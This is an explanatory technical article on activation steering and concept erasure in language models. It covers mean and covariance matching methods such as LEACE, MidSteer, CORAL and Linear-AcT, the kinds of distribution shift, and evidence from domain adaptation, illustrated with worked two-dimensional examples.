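# When matching the means and covariances of activations fails to transfer behavior

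## Activations, interventions and the kinds of distribution shift

As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or a piece of a word). An activation intervention is a fixed rule that edits these vectors while the model runs, for example by adding the same vector to each of them, to change what the model writes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, lists this kind of steering among the field's safety applications, along with knowledge editing and monitoring.

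Builders fit an intervention on particular prompts, perhaps a few hundred short requests in English. The model's users then write in Portuguese, paste in source code, or put the request at the end of a forty-page conversation, and an intervention that worked on the builder's prompts may not work on theirs. The builder's prompts make up the fitting distribution and the users' prompts the deployment distribution, and the two drift apart without anyone intending it. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) names time, location and user group as sources of drift between a model's fine-tuning prompts and the prompts it receives in use. Interventions are probably more exposed to this drift than the models themselves, because builders fit them on so little data. For example, *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) obtains a steering vector from 50 positive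 and 50 negative text samples, all of them synthetic.

### Activations as points in a plane

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough for a picture. Each activation in Gemma-3-4B, the small open model examined in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (Jafar, Ghani and colleagues, 2026), has 2,560.

Suppose a model refuses some requests and answers others, and we record one activation per request, at the last token before the reply begins. If activations had only two coordinates, each request would be a point in a plane. The answered requests might form a cloud with mean (1, 1), and the refused requests a cloud with mean (4, 2). The covariance of each cloud describes how far its points spread along each axis and whether the two coordinates tend to rise and fall together. It is a 2 × 2 matrix in this example and a 2,560 × 2,560 matrix for Gemma.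 Statisticians call the mean a first-order moment and the covariance, which averages products of two coordinates, a second-order moment.

The concept is the property that separates the two clouds, here refusing versus answering. The arrow from one center to the other, (3, 1), is the most common kind of steering vector, the difference between two class means. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* also describes training a linear classifier to tell the classes apart and using its weights as the vector. With either vector v, steering changes the activation h to h + αv, where the number α sets the strength. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) does the same at a chosen layer and generation position.

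When α is 1, adding (3, 1) moves the center of the answered cloud onto the center of the refused cloud. This is called mean matching. The answered cloud keeps its shape, so the two still differ if the refused cloud is narrower or more tilted. Mean-and-covariance matching uses an affine map (a linear transformation followed by a translation) to stretch and turn the cloud as well as move it.

A readout is any later step that turns the activation into an output. The simplest is a probe, a linear classifier trained on activations. In the plane, a probe is a straight line with "refuse" on one side and "answer" on the other. The rest of the network, from the edited layer to the last, is also a readout, but a far more complicated one. Matching means gives a guarantee about linear readouts only. If the two class means are equal, no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant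 guess, and if they differ, some linear classifier can. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, call this condition affine guardedness, which is also known as linear guardedness. Setting every activation to zero would satisfy it but would also erase everything else the activation carried, so Singh and colleagues look for the smallest edit that meets the condition.

### Domain adaptation

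Machine learning researchers studied transfer between distributions long before anyone steered a language model. In domain adaptation, a researcher has labeled examples from one distribution, the source, and only unlabeled examples from another, the target, and wants a classifier that works on the target. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (Kouw and Loog, 2019) illustrates this with patients from a hospital in Budapest and another in Long Beach, California. The inputs are age and cholesterol level, the label is whether the patient develops heart disease, and the Hungarian patients are younger on average. One remedy is to shift the Hungarian ages upward until the two groups overlap, train the classifier on the shifted data, and use it in California.

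Much later work does the same with features that a neural network learns. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) describe the hope that if the features have the same distribution in both domains, a classifier trained on the source will also work on the target. This assumes that some classifier has low joint error, meaning a low sum of its errors on source and target. It also assumes that a point in the plane corresponds to the same risk in both hospitals, and Kouw and Loog caution that matching the inputs does not imply this. A 50-year-old Hungarian whose age the shift has changed to 57 need not have the same risk as a 57-year-old Californian.

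The example corresponds closely to the case of activations. The fitting prompts are the source, and the deployment prompts are the target. The activation plays the role of age and cholesterol, and the concept plays the role of heart disease.

### Concept maps and domain maps

Matching moments serves two purposes that are easy to confuse because the arithmetic is so similar. A concept map moves the activations of one concept class onto those of another. For example, the steering function of Singh and colleagues can move the activations of toxic text onto those of non-toxic text, while leaving the activations of non-toxic text unchanged. A domain map moves deployment activations onto the fitting distribution so that an already fitted readout or steering vector can keep working. It changes where the prompts seem to come from and should leave the concept unchanged.

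Papers do not consistently distinguish steering vectors from domain maps by name. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) takes the same multiple-choice questions in English and in another language, averages the difference between their activations at the last token, and adds the result to prompts in the other language so that the model processes them more as it would English. The paper calls this activation steering, and the vector is a difference of means, but it is a domain map because the two groups of prompts differ in language and share their content. *ORBIT* (2026), a method for checking facts across languages, works in a similar way with parallel claims and evidence texts that share an image.

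Parallel texts are not always available. Jafar and colleagues had none for their probe, which predicts, before Gemma begins to write, whether its answer will be wrong. To adapt the probe to a new collection of questions, they used correlation alignment (CORAL). It estimates the covariance of the new activations from an unlabeled batch, here just under a hundred prompts, and transforms the old activations to match before training the probe. This moves the source toward the target, as in the hospital example. If the map is affine and invertible, the direction is mostly a matter of convenience, because one can instead keep the old probe and apply the inverse map to the new activations.

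Two concept classes and two prompt distributions make four cells. In the refusal example, with short English requests for fitting and long transcripts in deployment, they look like this:

| | Fitting prompts (short English requests) | Deployment prompts (long transcripts) |
|---|---|---|
| **Model answers** | Observed and labeled | Observed, usually mixed into an unlabeled pool |
| **Model refuses** | Observed and labeled | Usually never observed |

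A concept map compares the two cells of the left column, answered and refused short requests. A domain map compares the whole left column with the whole right column, pooling both classes in each unless labels or parallel texts allow a finer comparison. In deployment, the concept map must move answered long transcripts to where refused long transcripts would lie, but neither comparison treats refused long transcripts as a separate cell.

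The bottom right cell tends to be empty because people want an intervention where the model does not already behave as they wish, so examples of the desired behavior on those prompts are scarce. One could at least label outputs for refusal by reading them, but for concepts such as truthfulness, each label may require an expert. Before launch, the deployment prompts do not exist yet.

Reusing a difference-in-means vector therefore fills in the missing cell by assuming that refused and answered requests differ by the same arrow in both columns, so that the four means are the corners of a parallelogram. Suppose the long transcripts shift both clouds up by 5. The centers are now (1, 6) and (4, 7), and the arrow between them is still (3, 1). But if a probe's boundary was the line halfway between the old centers, at right angles to the arrow, that line now runs through the center of the answered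 requests. A domain map that shifts everything down by 5 fixes the probe and leaves the arrow unchanged.

### Covariate, label and conditional shift

Here p denotes probabilities under the fitting distribution, q denotes probabilities under the deployment distribution, h is an activation and y is its concept class. The joint distribution can be factored as p(y | h) p(h) or as p(h | y) p(y), and the kinds of shift differ in which factor changes between p and q.

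In covariate shift, the frequency of inputs changes but the relation from input to label does not, so p(h) ≠ q(h) but p(y | h) = q(y | h). For example, users might ask more about medicines and less about cooking, while the model still refuses exactly the requests it refused before. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) lists unfamiliar abbreviations and code or XML in the input as examples for language models.

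In label shift, also called prior shift, the frequencies of the classes change but the distribution of activations within each class does not, so p(y) ≠ q(y) but p(h | y) = q(h | y). For example, harmful requests of familiar kinds become more common, and the share of requests that the model refuses rises from 10 to 40 percent. In the plane, neither cloud moves, but one gains points relative to the other. In *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, Kouw and Loog (2018) give the example of a factory where a new maintenance policy leads to fewer faults.

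Conditional shift, in the sense of *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013), is a change in the distribution of activations within a class: p(h | y) ≠ q(h | y) for at least one y. It can occur when the same requests arrive in another language or inside long transcripts, and the model represents them differently. The size of the shift can depend on the layer. In a model that *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) examined, the activations of different languages overlap more in the middle layers than in the early or late ones, so translating prompts may cause a large conditional shift at one layer and a small one at another. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) treats long contexts and multi-turn conversations as distribution shifts that a probe must face in production.

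Names for the kinds of distribution shift are inconsistent. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, complained that authors use one name for different ideas and different names for one idea, and this still happens. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses "conditional shift" for a change in p(y | h), the relation from input to label, which others call concept shift or concept drift. That is a separate matter, in which old labels become wrong because, for example, a word that used to signal a complaint now signals praise, or a developer redefines what counts as toxic.

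The definitions also overlap. By Bayes' rule, p(h | y) equals p(y | h) p(h) / p(y), so a change in p(h) alone will usually alter the class clouds as well. When medical questions become more common, more of the refused requests are medical, and the mean of the refused cloud moves toward the medical region even though the model's rule for refusing has not changed. A covariate shift can therefore move the means used to compute a steering vector. Moreno-Torres and colleagues avoid the overlap by confining covariate shift to problems where the input determines the label, as in fraud detection, and label shift to problems where the label determines the input, as a disease determines its symptoms. Chatbot requests do not fit neatly into either category, because the user's intention shapes the prompt and the prompt determines whether the model refuses.

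Whether a shift condition holds can also depend on whether it is stated for prompts or for activations. If label shift holds for prompts, it also holds for activations, because when the prompts of each class keep their distribution, so do the activations that a fixed model computes from them. Covariate shift may not carry over in this way, as Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out for learned features in general in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*. Suppose the model refuses one prompt and answers another, but both have the same activation h at the chosen layer. If the answered prompt becomes more common, p(y | h) changes, even though the model treats each prompt exactly as before.

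Real shifts combine all of these changes. The nine medical collections of Jafar and colleagues include exam questions, official health pages and patient forums, so their vocabulary and format differ. Gemma's error rate on the test questions also varies, from 6.2 percent on two collections to 71.5 percent on another. One can compute statistics separately for each stratum (a subgroup such as a single topic, language or format), but the class mix may still vary within it.

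An unlabeled batch does not show which kind of shift has occurred. In the plane, the pooled mean of the requests is (1.3, 1.1) with 10 percent refusals and (2.2, 1.4) with 40 percent, although neither cloud has moved. The pooled mean would also be (2.2, 1.4) if the mix stayed at 10 percent and both clouds moved by (0.9, 0.3).

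## How mean and covariance matching builds an intervention

Concept maps and domain maps use the same formulas. Below, the source is the group of activations that the map moves, and the target is the group whose statistics the moved activations should match.

1. Run the model on prompts from both groups.
2. Choose a layer and a token position, and record one activation per prompt there.
3. Estimate the mean of each group and, if the map needs it, the covariance.
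4. Compute a matrix W and a vector b from these estimates.
5. While the model runs on new prompts, replace the activation h at that layer with Wh + b.

The number of prompts varies widely. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 prompts for each concept, while *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) uses about 100 paraphrases of a single fact to change that fact in a model. Most builders record activations at the last token of the prompt. In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) instead average over all tokens, which they found more robust.

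Editing several layers is more complicated because an edit at one layer changes what the later layers receive. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues therefore fit the first layer's map, then rerun the model with that map in place before recording activations for the second layer. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, attribute poor generalization to fitting each layer's map separately like this. They train all the maps together by gradient descent, on as few as 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, so they can no longer use the closed formula.

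A concept map should usually move only the source class, so the builder needs a rule for recognizing that class on new prompts. To reduce toxicity, Singh and colleagues edit an activation only if it lies closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. Scialanga and colleagues edit only when the prompt lies within a set distance of the center of the prompts used to fit the map. A map that applies to every activation needs no such rule, and Gaintseva and colleagues show that one can fold its W and b into the model's weights, so that it adds no overhead to generation.

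### Matching the means

Suppose again that the activations lie in the plane. The source activations have mean s = (0, 0), with variance 1 along the first axis and 4 along the second. The target activations have mean t = (3, 0), with variances 4 and 1. The coordinates are uncorrelated in both groups, so the covariance matrices are S = diag(1, 4) and T = diag(4, 1).

The translation h + (t − s) moves the source mean to the target mean. Of all the maps that do this, it moves the source activations by the smallest average squared distance. Any such map must move the activations by t − s on average, and its average squared distance equals the squared length of that average move plus the variance of the individual moves around it. The variance is zero only when every activation moves by exactly t − s. In the example, the translation sends the point (1, 2) to (4, 2), and the average squared distance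 is 3² = 9.

Singh and colleagues prove this for affine maps with Lagrange multipliers. The result justifies the difference-in-means vector, which people had used for some time without a justification. Their proof also shows that the solution is not unique when the source activations do not vary in some direction, because W can then do anything in that direction without changing the objective. This always happens when there are fewer prompts than coordinates, and the translation is then the cautious choice among many maps that achieve the same objective value.

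*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) proves the rule from the previous section that linear classifiers fail exactly when the class means are equal. A linear classifier's average score over a class equals its score at the class mean. For a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, the average loss over the class is at least the loss at that average score (Jensen's inequality). If the class means are equal, the classifier therefore can't do better than one that gives every activation the same score. Conversely, if the means differ, adding a suitable small linear term to the best constant score lowers the cross-entropy.

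A nonlinear classifier can still distinguish the source from the target after the translation. Both clouds in the example now have their center at (3, 0), but the source still has variance 4 along the second axis and the target has variance 1. A classifier that labels points "source" when they lie far from the horizontal axis will therefore do better than chance.

### Erasing or switching a concept

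Instead of moving one class onto the other, one can remove the difference between them. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, does this with the smallest possible affine edit. Let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of all activations with the classes pooled, and let δ = t − s. For two classes, the general formula of Belrose and colleagues reduces to

h − δ · [δᵀ Σ^(−1) (h − μ)] / [δᵀ Σ^(−1) δ].

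The fraction measures how far h lies from the pooled mean along the concept, adjusted for how much the activations vary in each direction. The edit subtracts that multiple of δ from h. With equal numbers from both classes, the pooled mean in the example is (1.5, 0), and LEACE sets the first coordinate of every activation to 1.5, so (1, 2) becomes (1.5, 2). Gaintseva and colleagues show that if the activations already have mean zero and identity covariance, LEACE reduces to the projection that removes the component along the steering vector.

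Singh and colleagues restate the general LEACE formula with the square root of the covariance and its inverse swapped, so the original paper's version is the one to implement.

Erasure suits concepts that should not affect a model's output, such as gender in a hiring tool. It is less suited to toxicity because, as Singh and colleagues point out, a model that can no longer distinguish toxic from non-toxic text might produce more toxic text.

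MidSteer, the method of Gaintseva and colleagues, generalizes LEACE from erasing a concept to replacing it with another. Suppose we want a model to write about motorcycles when a prompt asks for horses, and to leave everything else alone. Let c be the covariance between the activations and a label that is 1 for horse prompts and 0 for all others. This is a vector that points from the overall mean toward the mean of the horse prompts, with a length proportional to their share of the data. Let d be the same vector for motorcycles. MidSteer is the smallest affine edit after which the horse label has covariance d with the activations:

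h + (d − c) · [cᵀ Σ^(−1) (h − μ)] / [cᵀ Σ^(−1) c].

If d = 0, this is LEACE. If the data contain only two classes, then d = −c and the map is a reflection that swaps them. In the example, it sends (1, 2) to (2, 2), the source mean to (3, 0), and the target mean to (0, 0). If the data include other prompts, the map need not swap the classes. A motorcycle prompt stays roughly where it is if the horse and motorcycle directions are nearly orthogonal after accounting for Σ. Gaintseva and colleagues tested this on the image generator SDXL, where the reflection turned motorcycles into horses and MidSteer left them unchanged.

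The formula sends the mean of the horse prompts to μ plus a multiple of the motorcycle mean's offset from μ. That multiple is the ratio of motorcycle prompts to horse prompts in the fitting data, so the horse mean lands on the motorcycle mean only if the two kinds of prompt are equally common.

The optimality theorem is also a poor guide to how strongly to steer. Gaintseva and colleagues used MidSteer to switch toxicity to helpfulness in two chat models and scored the outputs' toxicity with an automatic classifier. At strength 1, the only strength the theorem covers, toxicity rose slightly, from 0.371 to 0.388 in Llama-2-7B-chat and from 0.265 to 0.283 in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. At strength 5, toxicity in Llama fell to 0.281 and helpfulness was unchanged. Ordinary steering at that strength left toxicity at 0.380 and badly damaged answers on unrelated topics. In Qwen, MidSteer's best score was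 0.245, about the same as ordinary steering.

### Matching the covariances as well

LEACE and MidSteer use a covariance only to decide which edit is smallest, and neither makes the covariances of the two classes equal. A map that sends the source onto both the mean and the covariance of the target needs a matrix W with W S Wᵀ = T. The one that moves the source least is

W = S^(−1/2) (S^(1/2) T S^(1/2))^(1/2) S^(−1/2), with b = t − Ws.

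Here S^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix, with no negative eigenvalues, whose square is S. When we multiply out W S W, the outer factors cancel and leave T. If the covariances are diagonal, W scales each axis by the ratio of the standard deviations along it. In the example, W = diag(2, 0.5) and b = (3, 0), so the point (1, 2) goes to (2, 1) + (3, 0) = (5, 1).

The point (1, 2) lies one standard deviation from the source mean along each axis, and (5, 1) lies one standard deviation from the target mean along each axis. The translation put the point at (4, 2), which is half a standard deviation from the target mean along the first axis and two along the second.

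The better fit requires a larger edit. The average squared distance is now 11 instead of 9, because the map also stretches the cloud along one axis and squeezes it along the other. In general, matching the covariance adds tr(S) + tr(T) − 2 tr((S^(1/2) T S^(1/2))^(1/2)) to the average squared distance, where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.

Singh and colleagues note that this map was already known from optimal transport, the problem of rearranging one distribution into another with the least total movement. If both groups are Gaussian, the map gives the edited source exactly the target's distribution, and no other map, linear or not, does so with a smaller average squared distance. Real activations are not Gaussian, but the map still matches both moments with the smallest average squared distance of any affine map, because the distance an affine map moves the source, averaged this way,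 depends only on the source's mean and covariance. Flamary, Lounici and Ferrari (2019), in *Concentration bounds for linear Monge mapping estimation and optimal transport domain adaptation*, add that it remains the best of all maps if the target is a stretched and shifted copy of the source, with no rotation.

When S = T, the formula gives W = I and the map is the plain translation. In *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) criticize difference-in-means steering because it is optimal transport only if the distributions of the two classes have the same shape. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues found that the shapes differ in the small model Gemma2-2B, where many coordinates have different standard deviations on toxic and non-toxic sentences.

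CORAL, the domain map from the previous section, matches the same moments in two steps. In *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, Sun, Feng and Saenko (2015) first whiten the source with S^(−1/2), making its coordinates uncorrelated with variance 1, and then recolor it with T^(1/2) to give it the target's covariance. In the example, whitening sends (1, 2) to (1, 1), recoloring sends that to (2, 1), and adding the target mean gives (5, 1) again. Sun and colleagues don't add the mean because they normalize their features to mean zero beforehand. CORAL's matrix T^(1/2) S^(−1/2) equals the minimal W when the two covariances have the same axes, as they do here. Otherwise, it is a different map that matches the same moments.

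### One coordinate at a time

Linear-AcT, the method of Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), avoids matrices by fitting a separate line for each coordinate. It sorts the coordinate's source values and target values, pairs them in order, and fits target = ω · source + β by least squares. The fitted ω is the ratio of the target's standard deviation to the source's, multiplied by the correlation between the two sorted lists. If the two distributions have the same shape, the correlation is 1 and the edited source has exactly the target's variance. Otherwise it has less.

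The paper's printed formula for ω divides by the target's sum of squares, but least squares requires dividing by the source's. In the example, the printed formula would swap which axis is stretched and which is squeezed, sending (1, 2) to (3.5, 4) instead of (5, 1).

Linear-AcT cannot change correlations between coordinates. Suppose both groups have mean zero and variance 1 along each axis, but the coordinates are uncorrelated in the source and have correlation 0.8 in the target. The line for each coordinate is then the identity, so the map leaves the activations unchanged. Sun and colleagues raise the same objection to normalizing each feature separately.

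As a safeguard when suppressing a concept, Rodríguez and colleagues also leave a coordinate unchanged if its value falls outside the range seen during fitting. They fit the line on only hundreds of sentences, and it is least reliable at the extremes.

The table lists where each map sends the point (1, 2), assuming Gaussian clouds and equal numbers from the two classes.

| Map | Statistics it uses | Result for (1, 2) |
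|---|---|---|
| Translation | Means of both groups | (4, 2) |
| LEACE | Means of both groups, pooled covariance | (1.5, 2) |
| MidSteer | Covariances between activations and labels, pooled mean and covariance | (2, 2) |
| Minimal mean-and-covariance map | Means and covariances of both groups | (5, 1) |
| CORAL, with the target mean added | Means and covariances of both groups | (5, 1) |
| Linear-AcT | Sorted values of each coordinate | (5, 1) |

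### What the guarantees cover

Activations of the same class may still cluster together after their means are matched, which researchers call bias by neighbors. Linear classifiers miss this clustering, but matching the covariances as well as the means removes it. Singh and colleagues compute the average squared distance between two random activations from the same class and between two from different classes, and measure the bias as the difference. They prove that their mean-and-covariance map reduces this difference to zero for any distribution.

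This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it can hold even when the covariances differ. The average squared distance is 2 tr(S) within the source class and tr(S) + tr(T) between classes with equal means, so the two are equal whenever the total variances are equal. In the example, both total variances are 5, so the plain translation already has zero bias by this measure, although the edited source is a tall cloud and the target is a wide one. Singh and colleagues caution that local neighborhoods can still reveal the class when the averages agree.

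Both guarantees hold only for the distribution that supplied the moments, and strictly only for the fitting sample. Suppose the deployment prompts shift both clouds up by 4, so the source mean is (0, 4) and the target mean is (3, 4). The translation still maps the source mean to the target mean. The mean-and-covariance map halves the second coordinate, so it sends the source mean to (3, 2), which misses the target by 2. A linear classifier can then separate the classes again. In general, if both means move by the same vector u, the translation has no error in the mean and the mean-and-covariance map has error Wu − u. Matching more moments can therefore make an intervention less robust, even to a shift that leaves the steering vector unchanged.

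The result also depends on the rule that selects which activations to edit. Singh and colleagues' proofs assume that the true class of every activation is known. In their experiment on biographies, a small neural network predicted the class with 96.8 percent accuracy. The edit was therefore applied to a few activations from the target class and missed a few from the source class, so the means no longer matched exactly.

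### Bias in biographies and toxicity in GPT-2

Singh and colleagues tested both maps in 2024 on models that are now old. Their numbers are mainly of historical interest, but they do show what matching the mean and matching the covariance each contributed.

The first test used Bios, a collection of short biographies from the web with labels for gender and 28 professions. Singh and colleagues turned each biography into one activation, moved the activations of men onto those of women, and then trained a linear classifier to predict the profession. For each profession, they measured the gap between the shares of women and men whom the classifier labeled correctly. The table gives the root mean square of these gaps over all professions, with the classifier's accuracy in brackets.

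| Model | No edit | Means matched | Means and covariances matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.155 (79.9%) | 0.141 (79.7%) | 0.093 (78.5%) |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 (67.6%) | 0.094 (67.0%) | 0.070 (66.0%) |
| Llama2-7b | 0.143 (78.6%) | 0.139 (79.7%) | 0.085 (78.3%) |

Matching means nearly halved the gap for GPT-2 but did almost nothing for Llama2-7b, where matching covariances brought most of the improvement. A gap remains even though no linear classifier can predict gender, probably because the means are matched across all men and all women and can still differ within a profession, such as between male and female nurses, which is where the gap is measured.

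Matching covariances also reduced gender clustering. After the full map, about 52 percent of a biography's 128 nearest neighbors shared its gender, which is the rate expected by chance. But when Singh and colleagues mapped representations of tweets in Standard American English onto those of tweets in African-American English before predicting sentiment, matching the means alone reduced bias about as much as matching both means and covariances.

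The second test measured whether the maps change what a model writes. Singh and colleagues fitted them to the last layer of GPT-2 large, using online comments that people had labeled for toxicity. The model then continued 10,000 non-toxic prompts, 25 times each, for up to 20 tokens, and a commercial classifier scored the continuations for toxicity. The average score of the most toxic continuation per prompt fell from 0.39 to 0.33 when the map matched only means, and to 0.29 when it also matched covariances. The share of toxic continuations fell from 25 percent to 16 percent and 9 percent, respectively. The text also became less natural, as its perplexity under a larger model rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with means alone and 30.7 with covariances added.

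Methods that trained the model further or ran extra models alongside it did better, with the best reaching 0.21. Singh and colleagues suggest part of the shortfall comes from fitting on the last token of each comment but editing at every token. They also left GPT-2's output layer unchanged, which matters for deployment because in Bios they trained the classifier after the edit, so it could adapt to the edited activations.

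### Estimating a covariance from too few prompts

The mean of Gemma's activations has 2,560 entries. The covariance has almost 3.3 million distinct entries, all of which must be estimated from the prompts. A covariance estimated from n activations has variance in at most n − 1 directions. With 100 prompts, the estimated variance is zero in at least 2,461 of the 2,560 directions, so the inverse in the formula for W does not exist.

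With more prompts than dimensions, the estimated covariance can be inverted, but the inverse may still be inaccurate. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and we draw ten times as many Gaussian samples as there are dimensions. Random-matrix theory predicts that the variances along the principal axes of the estimated covariance will range from about 0.47 to 1.73. For Gemma, ten samples per dimension would require 25,600 prompts. The smallest estimated variances distort the map most, because it divides by their square roots.

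Flamary and colleagues bound the error for the mean-and-covariance map. They require at least as many source samples as dimensions, and their bound shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The bound depends on each covariance's effective rank, which is its total variance divided by its largest variance in any direction. This can be far below the number of dimensions, so they call the rate dimension-free. But the theorem assumes that every direction has variance of at least a fixed positive constant, and under that assumption the effective rank grows with the dimension. The theorem is therefore a poor fit for activations that vary a lot in a few directions and hardly at all in the rest.

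The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariance toward a multiple of the identity. The simplest version adds a small number ε to every diagonal entry of S and T. Sun and colleagues did this with ε = 1 when they had 795 source images and 4,096 features, and accuracy hardly changed with smaller values.

Shrinkage reduces how much the map changes the covariance. In the two-dimensional example, setting ε = 1 changes the covariances to diag(2, 5) and diag(5, 2), and W becomes roughly diag(1.58, 0.63) instead of diag(2, 0.5). The edited source then has variances of 2.5 and 1.6, while the target has 4 and 1. As ε grows, W approaches the identity, so the map approaches a pure translation.

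Too little shrinkage is also dangerous because W can greatly stretch directions in which the source prompts happen not to vary. If the target has variance 1 in such a direction, W stretches it by the square root of (1 + ε)/ε, which is about 10 for ε = 0.01 and 1.7 for ε = 0.5. The fitting data would not reveal the problem, but a new prompt that differs from the source mean in that direction would have its deviation multiplied by about ten when ε = 0.01. If neither fitting group varies in a direction, both shrunken variances are ε and the map behaves like a translation, which is reasonable.

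Scialanga and colleagues used these two values of ε, 0.01 for GPT2-XL and 0.5 for Llama 2-7b, with about 100 paraphrases of each fact. Their results show that a covariance estimated from so few prompts can still be useful. They compared the mean-and-covariance map with a plain translation, using the same rule for when to edit. On paraphrases of the edited fact, the success rate rose from 35 to 85 percent in GPT2-XL and from 41 to 82 percent in Llama 2-7b. These test prompts were close to the fitting distribution because they restated the same fact as the fitting prompts. On questions that required combining the new fact with another, the success rate rose from 21 to 44 percent in Llama 2-7b but only from 48 to 50 percent in GPT2-XL.

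Another remedy is to reduce the number of dimensions. For the Bios test, Singh and colleagues projected the Llama2-7b activations onto the 768 directions of greatest variance. This makes the covariance much easier to estimate, but the guarantees then apply only to those directions. That was harmless in Bios because the profession classifier received only the 768 projected coordinates. An intervention on a running model, however, must return the whole activation. If the builder puts the discarded part back unchanged, it can still carry the concept, since a direction with little variance may separate the classes well.

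Linear-AcT simplifies further. It estimates only two numbers per coordinate, or 5,120 numbers for a layer of Gemma, and ignores all correlations between coordinates. Abdullaev and colleagues leave covariances out of their practical method because covariance matrices are large and noisy in high dimensions. Instead, they divide each class into clusters and combine translations between the clusters.

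Covariance estimation is easier for LEACE and MidSteer because they use one pooled covariance instead of one for each class. The pooled covariance requires no concept labels, so a builder can estimate it once per model from a broad set of prompts and reuse it for every concept. Gaintseva and colleagues estimated it from 50,000 prompts in under half an hour for a model with 14 billion parameters. When they varied the number of prompts for Llama-2-7B, performance largely leveled off at around 5,000.

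## What covariance alignment achieved in domain adaptation

Researchers had matched covariances for almost a decade before Singh and colleagues applied the idea to language model activations. The earlier researchers wanted image classifiers to keep working when the camera or background changed, and their early experiments are the main reason people trust the method. Later tests, with stronger baselines and more varied shifts, found smaller gains and some losses.

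### CORAL as a one-off transformation

The original CORAL method transforms the source features once, using the closed-form map described earlier, and the researcher then trains an ordinary classifier on the result. Sun and colleagues used a linear support vector machine, which places its boundary as far as possible from the training points on either side.

One test used images of ten kinds of office object, such as keyboards and laptops, from four sources: the Amazon website, a webcam, a digital SLR camera and the Caltech256 image collection. Training on one source and testing on another gives twelve shifts. For each shift, Sun and colleagues trained on 20 labeled images per category (8 when the source was the SLR camera) and averaged the accuracy over 20 random draws of these images. The table gives the average accuracy in this test and three others.

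| Test | Features | No adaptation | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 office objects, 12 shifts | Counts of local image patterns | 37.8% | 46.7% |
| 31 office objects, 6 shifts | Neural network fine-tuned on the source | 65.5% | 69.4% |
| 40 object classes, 6 shifts | Pretrained neural network | 38.5% | 40.2% |
| Positive and negative product reviews, 4 shifts | Word counts | 76.7% | 78.0% |

CORAL's effect on accuracy varied widely across shifts. In the first test, accuracy rose from 56 to 86 percent for a classifier trained on SLR images and tested on webcam images. When Sun and colleagues repeated that test with all the source images, CORAL still raised average accuracy from 41.1 to 48.8 percent, but accuracy fell on three of the twelve shifts. The largest drop was from 44.6 to 39.5 percent, for a classifier trained on Amazon images and tested on SLR images.

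CORAL's gain on text was small, although three rival methods did worse on the reviews than no adaptation. Sun and colleagues suggest that aligning covariances helps less on text because word counts are sparse and only weakly correlated. By that reasoning, CORAL should work better on the dense activations of a language model than on word counts.

### Deep CORAL as a training penalty

Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, replaced the one-off map with a penalty that applies while the network trains. For a layer with d features, whose covariance matrices are C_S on the source and C_T on the target, the penalty is

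L_CORAL = ‖C_S − C_T‖²_F / (4d²).

The squared Frobenius norm ‖·‖²_F is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. For the covariances diag(1, 4) and diag(4, 1) from the earlier example, the difference is diag(−3, 3), its squared norm is 18, and the penalty is 18/16, or about 1.13.

Each training step estimates both covariances from a small batch of images and adjusts the network to reduce the classification loss on labeled source images plus λ times the penalty. Sun and Saenko chose the weight λ so that the two terms were roughly equal by the end of training.

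Without the classification loss, the network could reduce the penalty to zero by mapping every image to the same point. Even when both losses are trained together, the network can still lower the penalty by shrinking its activations. If the penalized layer feeds a linear classifier, halving all its activations divides the penalty by 16, and doubling the classifier's weights restores the original outputs. A low penalty is therefore weak evidence that the activations from the two domains have the same shape.

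Sun and Saenko applied the penalty to the network's last layer, which had one output for each of the 31 office objects. Each batch of 128 images gave them about four examples per dimension. An intervention fitted on a hundred prompts has far fewer. Average accuracy over the six shifts was 70.1 percent without adaptation, 70.4 percent with one-off CORAL, 70.6 percent with a method that matched only the means, and 72.1 percent with Deep CORAL.

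When adapting from either of the two cameras to Amazon images, one-off CORAL was less accurate than the unadapted network (48.5 versus 51.1 percent from the SLR camera), while Deep CORAL was more accurate than both. The comparison is slightly imperfect because one-off CORAL used a support vector machine instead of the network's own classifier.

### When the readout cannot adjust

Both forms of CORAL train the classifier on the aligned features, either after the alignment or during it. An intervention on a frozen language model doesn't retrain the later layers, so they can't adapt if the edit distorts a direction they rely on.

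Sun and colleagues also tried the opposite direction, giving the target features the source's covariance, as a fixed readout requires, but this worked less well. They suggest that training a classifier on source features mapped into the target space lets it use the structure of the unlabeled target data as well as the source labels. Undoing the map afterward would not make the two procedures equivalent, because a support vector machine penalizes large weights and so learns a different boundary when its inputs are stretched.

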